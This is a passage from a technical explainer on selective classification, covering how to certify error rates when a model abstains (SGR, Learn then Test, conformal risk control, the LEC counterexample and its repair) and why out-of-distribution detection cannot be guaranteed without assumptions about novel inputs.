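This assumes that p is the true probability. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that p cannot be known exactly in practice, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) adds that it is especially hard to estimate with deep networks. Suppose an overconfident model assigns a probability of 0.85 to answers that are right only 70% of the time. With c = 0.2, the rule answers these inputs at an average cost of 0.30, while abstaining would cost 0.20.

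The cost c can also be hard to choose. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of setting it for an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. They prefer to let the user specify an acceptable error rate and have an algorithm find the threshold.

### Certifying an error rate by counting errors

The algorithm uses an exact binomial bound. Suppose the system, using a threshold fixed in advance, answers n calibration examples and gets k of them wrong. The upper bound on its selective error is the error rate b at which the probability of k or fewer errors in n answers is δ. If δ is 5%, the bound holds with 95% confidence.

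A system with error rate b answers n examples without a mistake with probability (1 − b)ⁿ. To certify an error rate of at most 1% at 95% confidence, this probability has to be at most 0.05 when b = 0.01. Since 0.99²⁹⁸ is 0.05004 and 0.99²⁹⁹ is 0.0495, certification takes 299 answers without an error, or 473 answers if there is one error. Certifying an error rate of at most 0.1% at the same confidence takes 2,995 error-free answers.

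These numbers include only the examples that the system answers. If it abstains on half of the calibration set, certifying an error rate of at most 1% takes about 600 labelled examples, and all the answers have to be right.

### Searching for the threshold

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), combines this bound with a binary search:

1. Sort the calibration examples by score.
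2. Use the middle example's score as the threshold, and count the answers and errors at or above it.
3. Compute the upper bound on the error rate.
4. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold, which answers more inputs. Otherwise, try a higher one. Each step halves the range that remains.
5. After log₂ m steps (rounded up) for m examples, return the last threshold and its bound.

The returned bound can be above the target, so the user should check it. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that the bound can be far from the target if the score ranks inputs badly.

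Each step of the search adds another bound that could fail. For 5,000 examples the search takes 13 steps, so SGR computes each bound with δ/13 instead of δ. The chance that at least one of the 13 bounds fails is then at most δ, the sum of their separate chances. This *union correction* raises the number of error-free answers needed for the 1% certificate from 299 to 554.

The 2017 experiments used the maximum softmax probability as the score and set δ to 0.001. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 93.5% of images correctly when it answered all of them. Geifman and El-Yaniv split each validation set in half, ran SGR on one half and measured the results on the other.

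| Images | Network | Target error | Measured error | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 10% | 9.38% | 59.5% |
| ImageNet | VGG-16 | 2% | 1.31% | 23.2% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 2% | 1.64% | 25.9% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 10% | 9.88% | 65.0% |

The choice of score affects how many inputs the system can answer at a given error rate. At a 60% answer rate on ImageNet, the softmax score gave an error rate of 10%. A score that measured how much the output varied when parts of the network were randomly switched off gave more than 20%.

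Geifman and El-Yaniv report tighter upper bounds than their formula gives. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the calibration half had about 31 errors in 3,911 answers, and the reported bound is 0.99%. At 99.9% confidence, the binomial formula gives about 1.3%, or 1.5% with the union correction. A bound of 0.99% holds with only about 88% confidence. The measured errors are still a fair test, and they stayed below the target in every experiment. But certifying 1% at the stated confidence would have required a stricter threshold and a lower answer rate.

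The proof also has a gap. It applies the bound as if each threshold were fixed in advance, even though the search picks each one based on how many errors earlier ones produced. Dividing δ by 13 is enough for 13 fixed thresholds, but the search could end up testing any of thousands.

### Why the loosest passing threshold can be unsafe

Lowering the threshold never increases false rejections. It can raise or lower selective error, which is the number of errors divided by the number of answers, because each extra answer increases the denominator and sometimes the numerator too.

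Suppose a calibration set has ten examples. Ranked from most to least confident, the model's first four answers are right, the next two are wrong and the last four are right. The target error rate among answered inputs is 20%.

| Examples answered | Errors | Selective error | Meets 20%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | Yes |
| 6 | 2 | 33% | No |
| 8 | 2 | 25% | No |
| 10 | 2 | 20% | Yes |

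A binary search that started by answering six examples would miss the target there and try only stricter thresholds, so it would never find that answering all ten meets the target. The system would then answer fewer inputs than it could, but the mistake is otherwise harmless. Checking every threshold and taking the loosest one that passes is more dangerous, because a threshold can pass by luck.

Suppose a model is wrong on 25% of inputs and its confidence score is unrelated to whether it is right. Every threshold then has a true selective error of 25%. But if the model gets the highest-scoring calibration example right, a threshold that accepts only that example has no calibration errors and passes. This happens in 75% of calibration sets, so the rule picks a passing threshold at least that often, despite its 25% true error.

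This example shows that no rule based on a finite calibration set can guarantee, for every possible distribution, that on average at most 20% of its answers are wrong. If a rule permits answers whenever the calibration results are good enough, this model will occasionally produce such results by luck, and 25% of the answers it then gives will be wrong. A rule can, however, keep the probability of such lucky results low.

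### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, do this by treating the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests:

1. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each candidate, assume that its true error rate exceeds the target α, and compute a p-value for that assumption.
3. Keep the candidates with p-values low enough to pass after a correction for the number of tests.
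4. Use any candidate that remains, usually the loosest.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every remaining candidate has an error rate of at most α. The user can therefore choose among them after seeing the results. This guarantee holds even if the error rate rises and falls as the threshold is lowered. In the example with the uninformative score, every candidate is unsafe, so with δ = 5% the procedure abstains on every input for at least 95% of calibration sets.

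For selective error, the p-value can come from the same binomial formula as before, as in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026). If a candidate threshold yields N answers, K of them wrong, its p-value is the probability of K or fewer errors in N answers when the true error rate is α.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds. With 20 candidates and δ = 5%, each needs a p-value of at most 0.0025. If the target error rate is 20% and the model answers 100 examples at a given threshold, that threshold passes only if at most 9 of the answers are wrong.

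*Fixed sequence testing* is less strict. It tests the candidates in an order chosen in advance, typically from the strictest threshold to the loosest, and stops at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5%, and the same candidate passes with up to 13 errors. But one early failure ends the search. If the strictest candidate answers only five examples, it fails even when all five answers are right, because a model with a 20% error rate gets five in a row right 33% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore also allow the search to start from several places, dividing δ among them.

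### Conformal risk control

Learn then Test controls the error of the threshold in use, with a stated confidence. *Conformal risk control* extends conformal prediction to other kinds of loss. It aims for an average guarantee, like the one for conformal p-values, and usually allows a looser threshold. It adds one imaginary example with the worst possible loss to the calibration set, then picks the loosest setting that keeps the average loss within the target.

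The proof compares this setting with the one we would choose if we could also see the new input and its label. The imaginary example makes the actual setting at least as cautious. If the loss is *monotonic*, meaning that more caution never increases it, the actual setting's loss is no higher. This step fails for selective error, which is not monotonic. In the ten-example table, answering eight inputs instead of ten is more cautious but raises the error rate from 20% to 25%.

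To fit selective error into this framework, one can assign a loss of 0 to an abstention, −α to a right answer and 1 − α to a wrong one, where α is the target error rate. With a 20% target, a right answer contributes −0.2 and a wrong one +0.8, so the average loss is zero or less exactly when the selective error is at most 20%. This removes the ratio of wrong answers to all answers, but the loss is still not monotonic, since answering one more input can lower or raise it.

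Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces monotonicity with *stability*, which measures how much the result changes when one example leaves the calibration set. Let K be the largest number of places by which the threshold moves in the sorted list when any one example is removed. The average loss can then exceed its target by at most

2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

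where E[K] is the average of K over calibration sets. With a 10% target, 1,000 examples and an average K of 3, this is 0.54 percentage points. K tends to be small when the score ranks answers well. It can be large when the error rate stays just above the target over a long stretch of thresholds, because a single example can then decide which of many thresholds passes.

Angelopoulos estimates the instability by resampling the calibration set with replacement and repeating the procedure on each new sample. No one has yet proved that this estimate is reliable for a finite calibration set.

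He tried the method on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration examples and a target accuracy of 90% among answered images. Without a correction, accuracy was just below 90%. Lowering the error target by the estimated excess, 0.006, brought it slightly above. Learn then Test at 90% confidence answered fewer images, and its results varied more between samples.

Angelopoulos presents the excess as a bound on selective error, but Wang and colleagues point out that converting average loss into selective error means dividing by the answer rate. An excess of 0.006 becomes 1 percentage point if the system answers 60% of inputs and 6 points if it answers 10%, so the bound is loosest for systems that rarely answer.

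### Limiting the number of candidate thresholds

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, instead restrict the search to a fixed list of m thresholds. They start from an example in which one threshold is perfectly safe, all the others have the same unacceptable average loss, and the results are independent.

Suppose the unsafe settings have an average loss of 30%, the target is 20% and there are 100 calibration examples. Each unsafe setting then has a 0.9% chance of passing by luck. With 10 unsafe settings, the rule's average loss is only 2.6%, because it nearly always selects the safe one. The average loss rises to 17.7% with 100 unsafe settings and 25.0% with 200, which is above the target. A finer list makes it more likely that at least one unsafe setting passes, while a larger calibration set makes each one less likely to pass.

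For losses between 0 and 1, they prove that the average loss exceeds the target by at most

√(log(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n log(2m))).

| Calibration examples | Excess with 100 thresholds | Excess with 200 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| 100,000 | 0.006 | 0.006 |

Doubling the length of the list barely changes the excess, but cutting the excess to a third takes about ten times as many examples. Aldirawi and colleagues also construct distributions for which the rule's excess is of order √(log m / n), so a better proof could improve the constants but not the general rate.

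Lowering the target by the same amount removes the excess, provided that the strictest setting on the list meets the lowered target. For selective error, abstaining on everything does not meet it, because its loss on the scale above is exactly zero, which leaves no room to lower the target. Some threshold must instead have a *margin*, which is its answer rate multiplied by the gap between the target and its error rate. With a 20% target, a threshold that answers 60% of inputs with a 10% error rate has a margin of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, which is just enough for 100 thresholds and 1,000 examples.

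The same condition matters in their object-detection experiment, which used 2,500 calibration images and a loss that combined missed objects with a penalty for too many detections. Standard conformal risk control exceeded its 33% target in about 48% of 3,000 random splits, which is compatible with a guarantee that holds only on average. The corrected rule exceeded 33% in about 1% of splits. However, the guarantee did not cover this result, because the correction lowered the target to about 29% and even the strictest setting had a measured loss of about 32%.

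Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, accept a threshold only if every stricter candidate also passes. In the ten-example table, this would rule out answering all ten, since answering six or eight fails. With a 15% error target, their language models answered 46.2% of the conversational questions in CoQA with an average error rate of 14.3%, and 58.7% of the medical exam questions in MedMCQA with an error rate of 13.8%. These answer rates were 6 to 7 percentage points higher than with a standard confidence bound. But the guarantee holds only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set.

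### A counterexample to linear expectation constraints

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, claimed an exact guarantee for finite calibration sets. LEC, short for "linear expectation constraints", uses the loss described above, −α for a right answer and 1 − α for a wrong one. It adds up the losses on the calibration examples from most to least confident and picks the loosest threshold at which the total is −1 or lower. With a 20% target, reaching that total takes at least five right answers. The method was attractive because it answered more questions than methods based on confidence bounds, with a gain of 9% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA.

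The guarantee is false. In 2026 Wang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on LEC, published an exact counterexample. The model in it is always right on the most confident 10% of inputs, always wrong on the next 10%, always right on the next 40% and always wrong on the last 40%. Its true selective error rises and falls with the answer rate:

| Inputs answered | True selective error |
|---|---|
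| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 16.7% |
| 100% | 50% |

The target error rate is 20%, and there are 25 calibration examples. They went through all 3,276 ways the examples can fall into the four groups and calculated that LEC answers 26.0% of inputs on average and gets 20.8% of its answers wrong. This slightly exceeds the target, even though a perfectly safe threshold exists. Read literally, LEC's formula places the threshold slightly lower, which raises the error to 25.0%.

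The original proof wrongly assumes that the new input is still interchangeable with the calibration examples after they have determined the threshold. LEC picks a threshold that works well on those examples, so their losses at that threshold tend to be lower than a new input's. A monotonic loss would compensate for this, but the selective loss is not monotonic.

The uninformative score from earlier is a simpler case in which LEC fails. If the model is wrong on 25% of inputs, it gets the five most confident calibration examples right in 24% of calibration sets. With those sets, LEC answers some inputs, and a quarter of the answers are wrong.

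Wang and colleagues tested LEC on three question-answering benchmarks with four Qwen language models and five target error rates, using 100 random splits for each of the 60 combinations. The overall error rate exceeded the target in 21 combinations. Most of these excesses were small enough to be due to chance, but four, all on TriviaQA, were harder to explain that way. With a 5% target, for example, one model answered 2.6% of the TriviaQA questions and got 7.3% of those answers wrong.

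### Repairing the method with a safety margin

The repaired method, SC-LEC, first finds a threshold with a proven margin and then spends that margin on extra answers. It uses separate sets of data for each stage:

1. Choose 20 candidate thresholds from one set of scores.
2. Use a second, labelled set to compute a lower bound on each candidate's margin, with 95% confidence that all the bounds hold.
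3. Select a candidate with a positive bound as the *anchor*.
4. Use the bound to calculate how many examples below the anchor the final threshold may go.
5. Within that window, use a third, labelled set to pick the loosest threshold that passes.

The window is small enough for the margin to cover the worst case, in which every extra answer is wrong. In one run on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, the certified margin was 0.0806 and the final calibration set had 2,738 examples. With a 20% target, each wrong answer costs 0.8, so the window is 2,739 × 0.0806 / 0.8, or 275 examples after rounding down. (The full formula also allows for the chance that the anchor fails on the final calibration set, which is negligible here.)

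Wang and colleagues call this direct version SC-D. Another version, SC-S, follows Angelopoulos in bounding how far the threshold can move when one example is removed. SC-S allowed smaller windows, and at the 20% target it could not certify any threshold on TriviaQA for any of the four models.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B with a 20% target. The score was based on how evenly the model spread its probability over the options or, for TriviaQA, on the average log-probability of the words in its answer. Each cell gives the answer rate, with the selective error in brackets.

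| Benchmark | LEC | Anchor alone | SC-D | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 100.0% (16.0%) | 67.3% (5.4%) | 77.5% (7.8%) | 99.9% (16.0%) |
| ARC-Challenge | 99.9% (4.7%) | 93.3% (2.6%) | 99.9% (4.7%) | 99.6% (4.6%) |
| TriviaQA | 63.8% (20.2%) | 37.2% (9.9%) | 39.0% (10.4%) | 57.7% (16.9%) |

On CommonsenseQA, the model is wrong on 16% of all questions, so it could answer every one and still meet the target, but SC-D abstains on more than a fifth of them. Many of these abstentions occur because SC-D selects the anchor with the largest certified margin, which tends to be a strict threshold. Selecting the loosest certified anchor instead raises the answer rate to 99.97% on CommonsenseQA and 53.2% on TriviaQA.

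The extra answers are also wrong more often than the rest. On CommonsenseQA, SC-D adds about 10 answers per 100 questions to those of the anchor, and 23% of the added answers are wrong. The overall error rate stays below 20% only because the anchor's answers are more accurate.

Learn then Test, the older method, usually answers more questions than SC-D. It answered more in 51 of the 60 combinations and fewer in six, all on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. In the other three, neither method answered anything. These counts were the same when Learn then Test used only the final calibration set, which is less than half the labelled data that SC-D used.

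SC-D's limit applies to an average over possible final calibration sets, with 95% confidence in the anchor's margin, while Learn then Test gives 95% confidence in the threshold that the user will deploy. Wang and colleagues accept that Learn then Test may be better for a system with a fixed threshold.

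## Why these guarantees do not cover novel inputs

The guarantees so far limit how many familiar inputs the system rejects, or how many of its answers to familiar inputs are wrong. They do not limit the missed-novelty rate, because a calibration set of familiar inputs is compatible with any such rate from 0% to 100%.

In the bell-curve example, familiar scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and a threshold of 1.36 rejects 5% of familiar inputs. The novel scores could have any of these distributions:

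| Novel scores | Missed-novelty rate |
|---|---|
| Mean −3, standard deviation 1 | 0% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 2 | 25% |
| Same distribution as all familiar scores | 95% |
| Same distribution as the familiar scores above the threshold | 100% |

The calibration set contains no novel inputs, so it and the threshold are the same in all four cases. The 100% case is possible with any score and any threshold. If a kind of novel input has the same scores as the familiar inputs that the system answers, the system answers all of those novel inputs too. Raising the threshold doesn't prevent this unless the system then abstains on everything, because novel inputs could have the same scores as the familiar inputs it still answers.

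The novel inputs in that case are chosen to suit the threshold, which may seem unfair, but a system can miss 95% of novel inputs without such a choice. If novel and familiar inputs have the same score distribution, a system that rejects 5% of familiar inputs also rejects 5% of novel ones. So no rule can guarantee both a false rejection rate of 5% and a missed-novelty rate below 95% for every kind of novel input. Abstaining at random on 5% of inputs gives the same worst-case guarantee.

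Some real detectors do worse than that. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 scores on the 655 out-of-class images they had found in ImageNet's validation set. One of the scores, DICE, drops some of the classifier's weights before computing an energy score. At the DICE threshold where one classifier answered 95% of familiar images, it answered 97.3% of the novel ones.

A better score can't remove the problem either. The ideal score that Paplhám and colleagues derive for detecting novel inputs depends on the densities of both familiar and novel inputs, and we can't estimate the density of novel inputs from familiar data. Abstaining wherever familiar inputs are rare amounts to assuming that novel inputs are spread evenly over the input space.

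### What makes novelty detection learnable

Some assumption about novel inputs is therefore necessary. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) worked out which assumptions are enough. In their set-up, an algorithm receives n labelled familiar examples and picks a classifier from a fixed collection, the *hypothesis space*. Each classifier assigns an input to a familiar class or labels it "novel". The problem is *learnable* if, as n grows, the algorithm's expected loss approaches that of the best classifier in the collection, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

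Let π be the fraction of inputs that are novel. A classifier's total loss is (1 − π) times its loss on familiar inputs plus π times its loss on novel ones. The algorithm is trained only on familiar examples, so the classifier it returns can't depend on π. To do well at every π, that classifier must be close to the best on each kind of input.

When familiar and novel inputs overlap, in-distribution data isn't enough to guarantee the best choice between answering and abstaining. Suppose 20% of familiar inputs and 20% of novel inputs fall in a region where they can't be told apart. Let π be the fraction of all inputs that are novel, and assign a loss of 1 to answering a novel input or abstaining on a familiar one. In that region, answering has an expected loss of 0.2π, and abstaining has an expected loss of 0.2(1 − π). If 10% of inputs are novel, the losses are 0.02 for answering and 0.18 for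 abstaining. If 90% are novel, the losses are reversed, so an algorithm can't determine which choice is better without the value of π.

Fang and colleagues use this argument to prove that novelty detection is not learnable over all possible distributions, unless every classifier in the hypothesis space rejects exactly the same inputs. They also prove that it can fail when familiar and novel inputs never overlap. This second result has three conditions:

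- For every input, at least one classifier in the hypothesis space calls it novel.
- The hypothesis space has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that its classifiers can split into "familiar" and "novel" in every possible way.
- There is no limit on how many distinct inputs a classifier may accept as familiar.

Common neural networks have a finite VC dimension, which makes ordinary classification learnable but does not guarantee that out-of-distribution detection is. In a longer version of the paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. In-distribution data may therefore not even be enough to learn how to rank inputs.

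They also identify restrictions that make the problem learnable:

- **Finitely many possible inputs, with no overlap.** For large enough neural networks, and for thresholds on their softmax or energy scores, this is both necessary and sufficient. Digital images technically qualify, but there are about 10^7398 possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. One algorithm that meets the definition answers only inputs it has seen before, which is no use at that scale.
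- **Finitely many familiar distributions.** If the input space is bounded, the problem is learnable exactly when, for each familiar distribution, a single classifier is nearly optimal both for it and for every novel distribution that might accompany it.
- **A known region that familiar and novel inputs fill together.** Their combined density must stay between fixed limits, and the hypothesis space must contain a perfect classifier and not be too complex. Whatever part of the region the familiar inputs leave empty must then be novel.
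- **A minimum distance between familiar and novel inputs.** In a closed and bounded input space, a nearest-neighbour detector can then learn the task.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the number of examples needed depend on the distributions. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between familiar and novel inputs does not guarantee learnability. In their counterexample, inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and all novel inputs equal one unknown number. No finite sample of familiar inputs reveals which number it is. The example also disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is enough for learnability when a perfect classifier exists.

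Without further assumptions, it is provably impossible for any algorithm to guarantee an expected error below π(1 − π), where π is the fraction of inputs that are novel and the error counts both missed novel inputs and false rejections. If 5% of inputs are novel, this limit is 4.75%, compared with an error of 5% from never abstaining.

Several extra assumptions make the relaxed problem learnable. Each row below also requires no overlap, and the last column shows when one sample size works for all allowed distributions.

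| Extra assumption | Learnable? | With one sample size for all? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Known minimum distance between familiar and novel inputs | Yes | Yes, if familiar inputs lie in a region of known maximum width |
| Familiar or novel density is smooth, to a known degree | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| Familiar inputs fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
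| Familiar inputs fill a convex region and have a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

If novel inputs are known to lie at least a distance τ from familiar ones, the algorithm draws a ball of radius τ around each training example and answers only inputs inside a ball. It never answers a novel input, and false rejections become rarer as the balls fill the familiar region. Filling that region can take a great many examples. A ten-dimensional cube with sides of 10τ needs at least 3.9 billion balls, although real data may occupy only a small part of such a space. The guarantee also depends on τ, and we can't learn from familiar data how close novel inputs will come.

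### Near and far novel inputs at one threshold

These are worst-case results, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks are easier than the worst case. How much easier they are depends heavily on the novel inputs. *Far* inputs, unlike near ones, differ from familiar inputs in both content and style.

Rozumnyi and colleagues measured missed-novelty rates for a strong ImageNet classifier, EVA02-L. They set each score's threshold at the 5th percentile of its values on 48,365 familiar images and used that threshold for all novel datasets. The table shows results for ViM, which combines logits with the network's internal features, and Mahalanobis++, which measures how far those features lie from the averages of the familiar classes.

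| Score | Novel images | Missed-novelty rate |
|---|---|---|
| ViM | Plants (iNaturalist) | 1.2% |
| ViM | Classes similar to ImageNet's (SSB hard) | 33.1% |
| ViM | Out-of-class images from ImageNet's validation set | 68.2% |
| Mahalanobis++ | Varied photographs (OpenImage-O) | 5.8% |
| Mahalanobis++ | Hand-checked images of other classes (NINCO) | 16.9% |
| Mahalanobis++ | Out-of-class images from ImageNet's validation set | 65.0% |

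The same ViM threshold misses about one in 80 novel images on one dataset and two in three on another. The choice of score matters much less than the choice of dataset. On the validation-set images, the softmax score misses 70.5%, the maximum logit 67.8% and the energy score 67.2%.

Some of the intermediate figures are too high because older "novel" datasets include images of ImageNet classes, which the system is right to answer. On a cleaned sample of SSB hard, the best score misses 24.0% of images, compared with 33.1% for the best score on the full set. The 655 validation-set images don't have this problem because annotators checked each one. With so few images, chance could shift the measured rate by up to about 4 percentage points.

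These images are an unusually hard test, however, because ImageNet's original annotators had mistaken each one for one of the 1,000 classes. More than half show a close relative of the labelled class, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. For a skin clinic, a rare condition that resembles eczema is more like these cases than like a photograph of a kitchen table.

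Better classifiers help more with novel inputs that are far from the training data than with those near it. With the best score chosen for each dataset, replacing an older ResNet-50 classifier with EVA02-L cuts the missed-novelty rate from 31.4% to 1.2% on plants, which are far from the training data, but only from 80.2% to 65.0% on the validation-set images, which are near it.

AUROC does not always reflect these differences. On EVA02-L, the best AUROC is almost the same for the validation-set images (84.2%) and another hard dataset, IN1k-OOD (83.3%), but the lowest missed-novelty rate is 65.0% for the validation-set images and 48.2% for IN1k-OOD.

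Information about the novel classes helped most. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight models that classify an image by comparing it with written class names. Adding the correct names of the novel classes as further options reduced the average missed-novelty rate from 77.8% to 13.8%. The models could already tell most of these images apart, but a designer wouldn't know which names to add.

### Errors when some inputs are novel

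As in the clinic example, every answer to a novel input is wrong. Let π be the novel fraction, r the false rejection rate, m the missed-novelty rate and e the error rate on the familiar inputs that the system answers. Out of all inputs, the system answers a share (1 − π)(1 − r) that are familiar and a share πm that are novel, so

selective error = [(1 − π)(1 − r)e + πm] / [(1 − π)(1 − r) + πm].

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 5% are novel. The false rejection rate is 5%, the missed-novelty rate is 40%, and the system gets 2% of its answers to familiar inputs wrong.

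- Of the 9,500 familiar inputs, it rejects 475 and answers 9,025, getting about 180 wrong.
- Of the 500 novel inputs, it rejects 300 and answers 200, getting all 200 wrong.

The model makes about 380 mistakes in 9,225 answers, a selective error of 4.1%. This is about twice the 2% that someone would measure on familiar inputs. Only 300 of the 775 rejected inputs (39%) are novel, so a person reviewing them would mostly see familiar cases.

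The next table changes only the missed-novelty rate, using the plant and validation-set figures from above as examples.

| Missed-novelty rate | Selective error | Novel share of rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 2.1% | 51% |
| 40% | 4.1% | 39% |
| 65% | 5.4% | 27% |
| 100% | 7.1% | 0% |

The last row gives a crude guarantee. Assuming the 5% false rejection rate and 2% error rate on familiar inputs hold, selective error can't exceed 7.1% if at most 5% of inputs are novel, even if the system answers every novel input. To guarantee selective error below 5%, the novel fraction would have to stay below about 2.9%.

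The rejection rate alone doesn't show how many novel inputs the system misses. In the example, the system rejects 7.75% of inputs instead of the expected 5%. It would also reject 7.75% if 10% of inputs were novel and it missed 67.5% of them, but its selective error would then be 9.2% instead of 4.1%. Someone who knew the fraction of novel inputs could tell these cases apart, provided the familiar inputs hadn't also changed.

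### Estimating missed novelty from an unlabelled sample

Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018) turn this idea into an algorithm in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*. (They are a different team from the one that proposed the energy score.) One of their examples is a survey that identifies insects in freshwater samples, where some specimens belong to species missing from the training data. Biologists may know roughly how common such specimens are.

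The algorithm needs a clean sample of familiar inputs, an unlabelled sample that contains some novel ones, and the novel fraction π of the unlabelled sample. It works as follows:

1. Compute the confidence score of every input in both samples.
2. For each possible threshold, find the share of each sample that the system would answer. Call these shares C for the clean sample and U for the unlabelled one.
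3. Estimate the missed-novelty rate as [U − (1 − π)C] / π.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which this estimate is at most a target q, such as 5%.

The formula subtracts the familiar inputs' contribution from U and attributes the rest to novel inputs. In the example above, C is 95% and U is 92.25%, so the estimate is (0.9225 − 0.95 × 0.95) / 0.05 = 40%, which is correct. The algorithm would then raise the threshold until the estimate fell to 5%.

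Dividing by a small π magnifies chance errors. With 10,000 inputs in each sample, the 40% estimate has a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the missed-novelty rate is at most q + ε if each sample contains more than

½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − π)/π)²

inputs. The table shows this number when q, ε and δ are all 5%, which gives 95% confidence that the system misses at most 10% of novel inputs. It also shows what the team found in simulations with only 10,000 inputs per sample, averaged over 100 runs.

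| Novel fraction | Inputs per sample required by the theorem | Missed-novelty rate with 10,000 | False rejection rate with 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.6 million | 8.2% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 1.33 million | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 315,000 | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 71,000 | 5.1% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 7,900 | 5.0% | 1.4% |

In these simulations, the ideal threshold would miss 5% of novel inputs and reject 1.4% of familiar ones. Averaged over 100 runs, the algorithm comes close to this with far less data than the theorem requires, although some individual runs may have done worse. The algorithm does poorly when novel examples are very scarce. With 100 inputs per sample and a novel fraction of 1%, the unlabelled sample has about one novel input, and the system missed 29% of novel inputs on average.

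The quality of the score affects the false rejection rate but not the guarantee. Across six standard datasets, that rate ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%. It was higher on image datasets, especially one of handwritten digits, where the detector could not distinguish many novel digits from familiar ones.

### What an upper limit on the novel fraction costs

People rarely know exactly what fraction of inputs will be novel. Liu and colleagues prove that an upper limit on this fraction is enough if, at every threshold, the system answers novel inputs no more often than familiar ones. This condition is mild, but it failed with the DICE score, when the system answered 97.3% of novel images and 95% of familiar ones.

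Underestimating the fraction of novel inputs is dangerous. In the example, if the fraction were assumed to be 3% instead of 5%, the formula would give a missed-novelty rate of 3.3% instead of the true 40%. The algorithm would then accept a threshold that lets through 200 of the 500 novel inputs.

Overestimating the share of novel inputs is safe but can cause many false rejections. Suppose 5% of inputs are novel and the upper limit is 6%. A sixth of the inputs the algorithm counts as novel are then really familiar. To catch 95% of the inputs it counts as novel, the algorithm must reject most of this familiar sixth, which it can do only by rejecting most familiar inputs. Even with unlimited data and a score that separates novel from familiar inputs perfectly, it would have to reject at least 70% of familiar inputs. An upper limit of 5.5% would still force it to reject at least 45%.

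The team saw the same effect in its experiments. When they overestimated the novel fraction by 0.2 to 1 percentage points, the system caught 1 to 5 percentage points more of the novel inputs, but its false rejection rate rose by 1 to 34 points. They had not found a way to estimate a tight, guaranteed upper limit on the novel fraction.

An expert could inspect some of the unlabelled inputs to estimate the fraction. If 50 out of 1,000 were novel, the upper limit at 95% confidence would be about 6.3%, which is too loose to avoid these false rejections. However, the designer could then use those 50 novel inputs to test a threshold directly. By the binomial bound from the previous section, a threshold fixed in advance that rejects 29 out of 29 novel inputs has a missed-novelty rate of at most 10%, with 95% confidence. At a novel fraction of 5%, finding 29 takes about 580 inspections, compared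 with the theorem's 1.33 million inputs per sample. The unlabelled method makes more sense when inspection is very expensive, as when confirming a rare skin condition requires a biopsy.

Both approaches assume that future novel inputs will come from the same distribution as those in the sample. The guarantee still holds if the fraction of novel inputs changes later, but it no longer applies if new kinds of novel input appear. Liu and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for an insect survey but not when an adversary chooses the inputs.

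## Building stand-ins for novel inputs from familiar data

A designer who has no sample of novel inputs can build stand-ins for them from familiar data. The designer usually scores the stand-ins along with some familiar examples, then chooses the threshold with the lowest detection error, which is the average of the false rejection and missed-novelty rates.

How well the threshold works on real novel inputs depends on how closely the stand-ins' scores match the scores of those inputs. The table shows the thresholds that three kinds of stand-in would give in the bell-curve example, where familiar scores average 3 and real novel scores average 0 with twice the spread.

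| Stand-in scores | Threshold | Familiar inputs rejected | Stand-ins answered | Real novel inputs answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy (mean −3, standard deviation 1) | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| Same as real novel inputs | 1.58 | 8% | 21% | 21% |
| Too hard (mean 2, standard deviation 1) | 2.5 | 31% | 31% | 11% |

The designer can't see the last column. With easy stand-ins, the detector looks almost perfect but answers half of real novel inputs.

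At any threshold, the last two columns can differ by at most the *total variation distance* between the two score distributions, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to the same set of scores. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) uses the same distance to study when synthetic anomalies can be used to rank detectors correctly. But measuring it requires real anomalies, and the paper acknowledges that their distribution can't be estimated in practice.

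### Misclassified familiar examples

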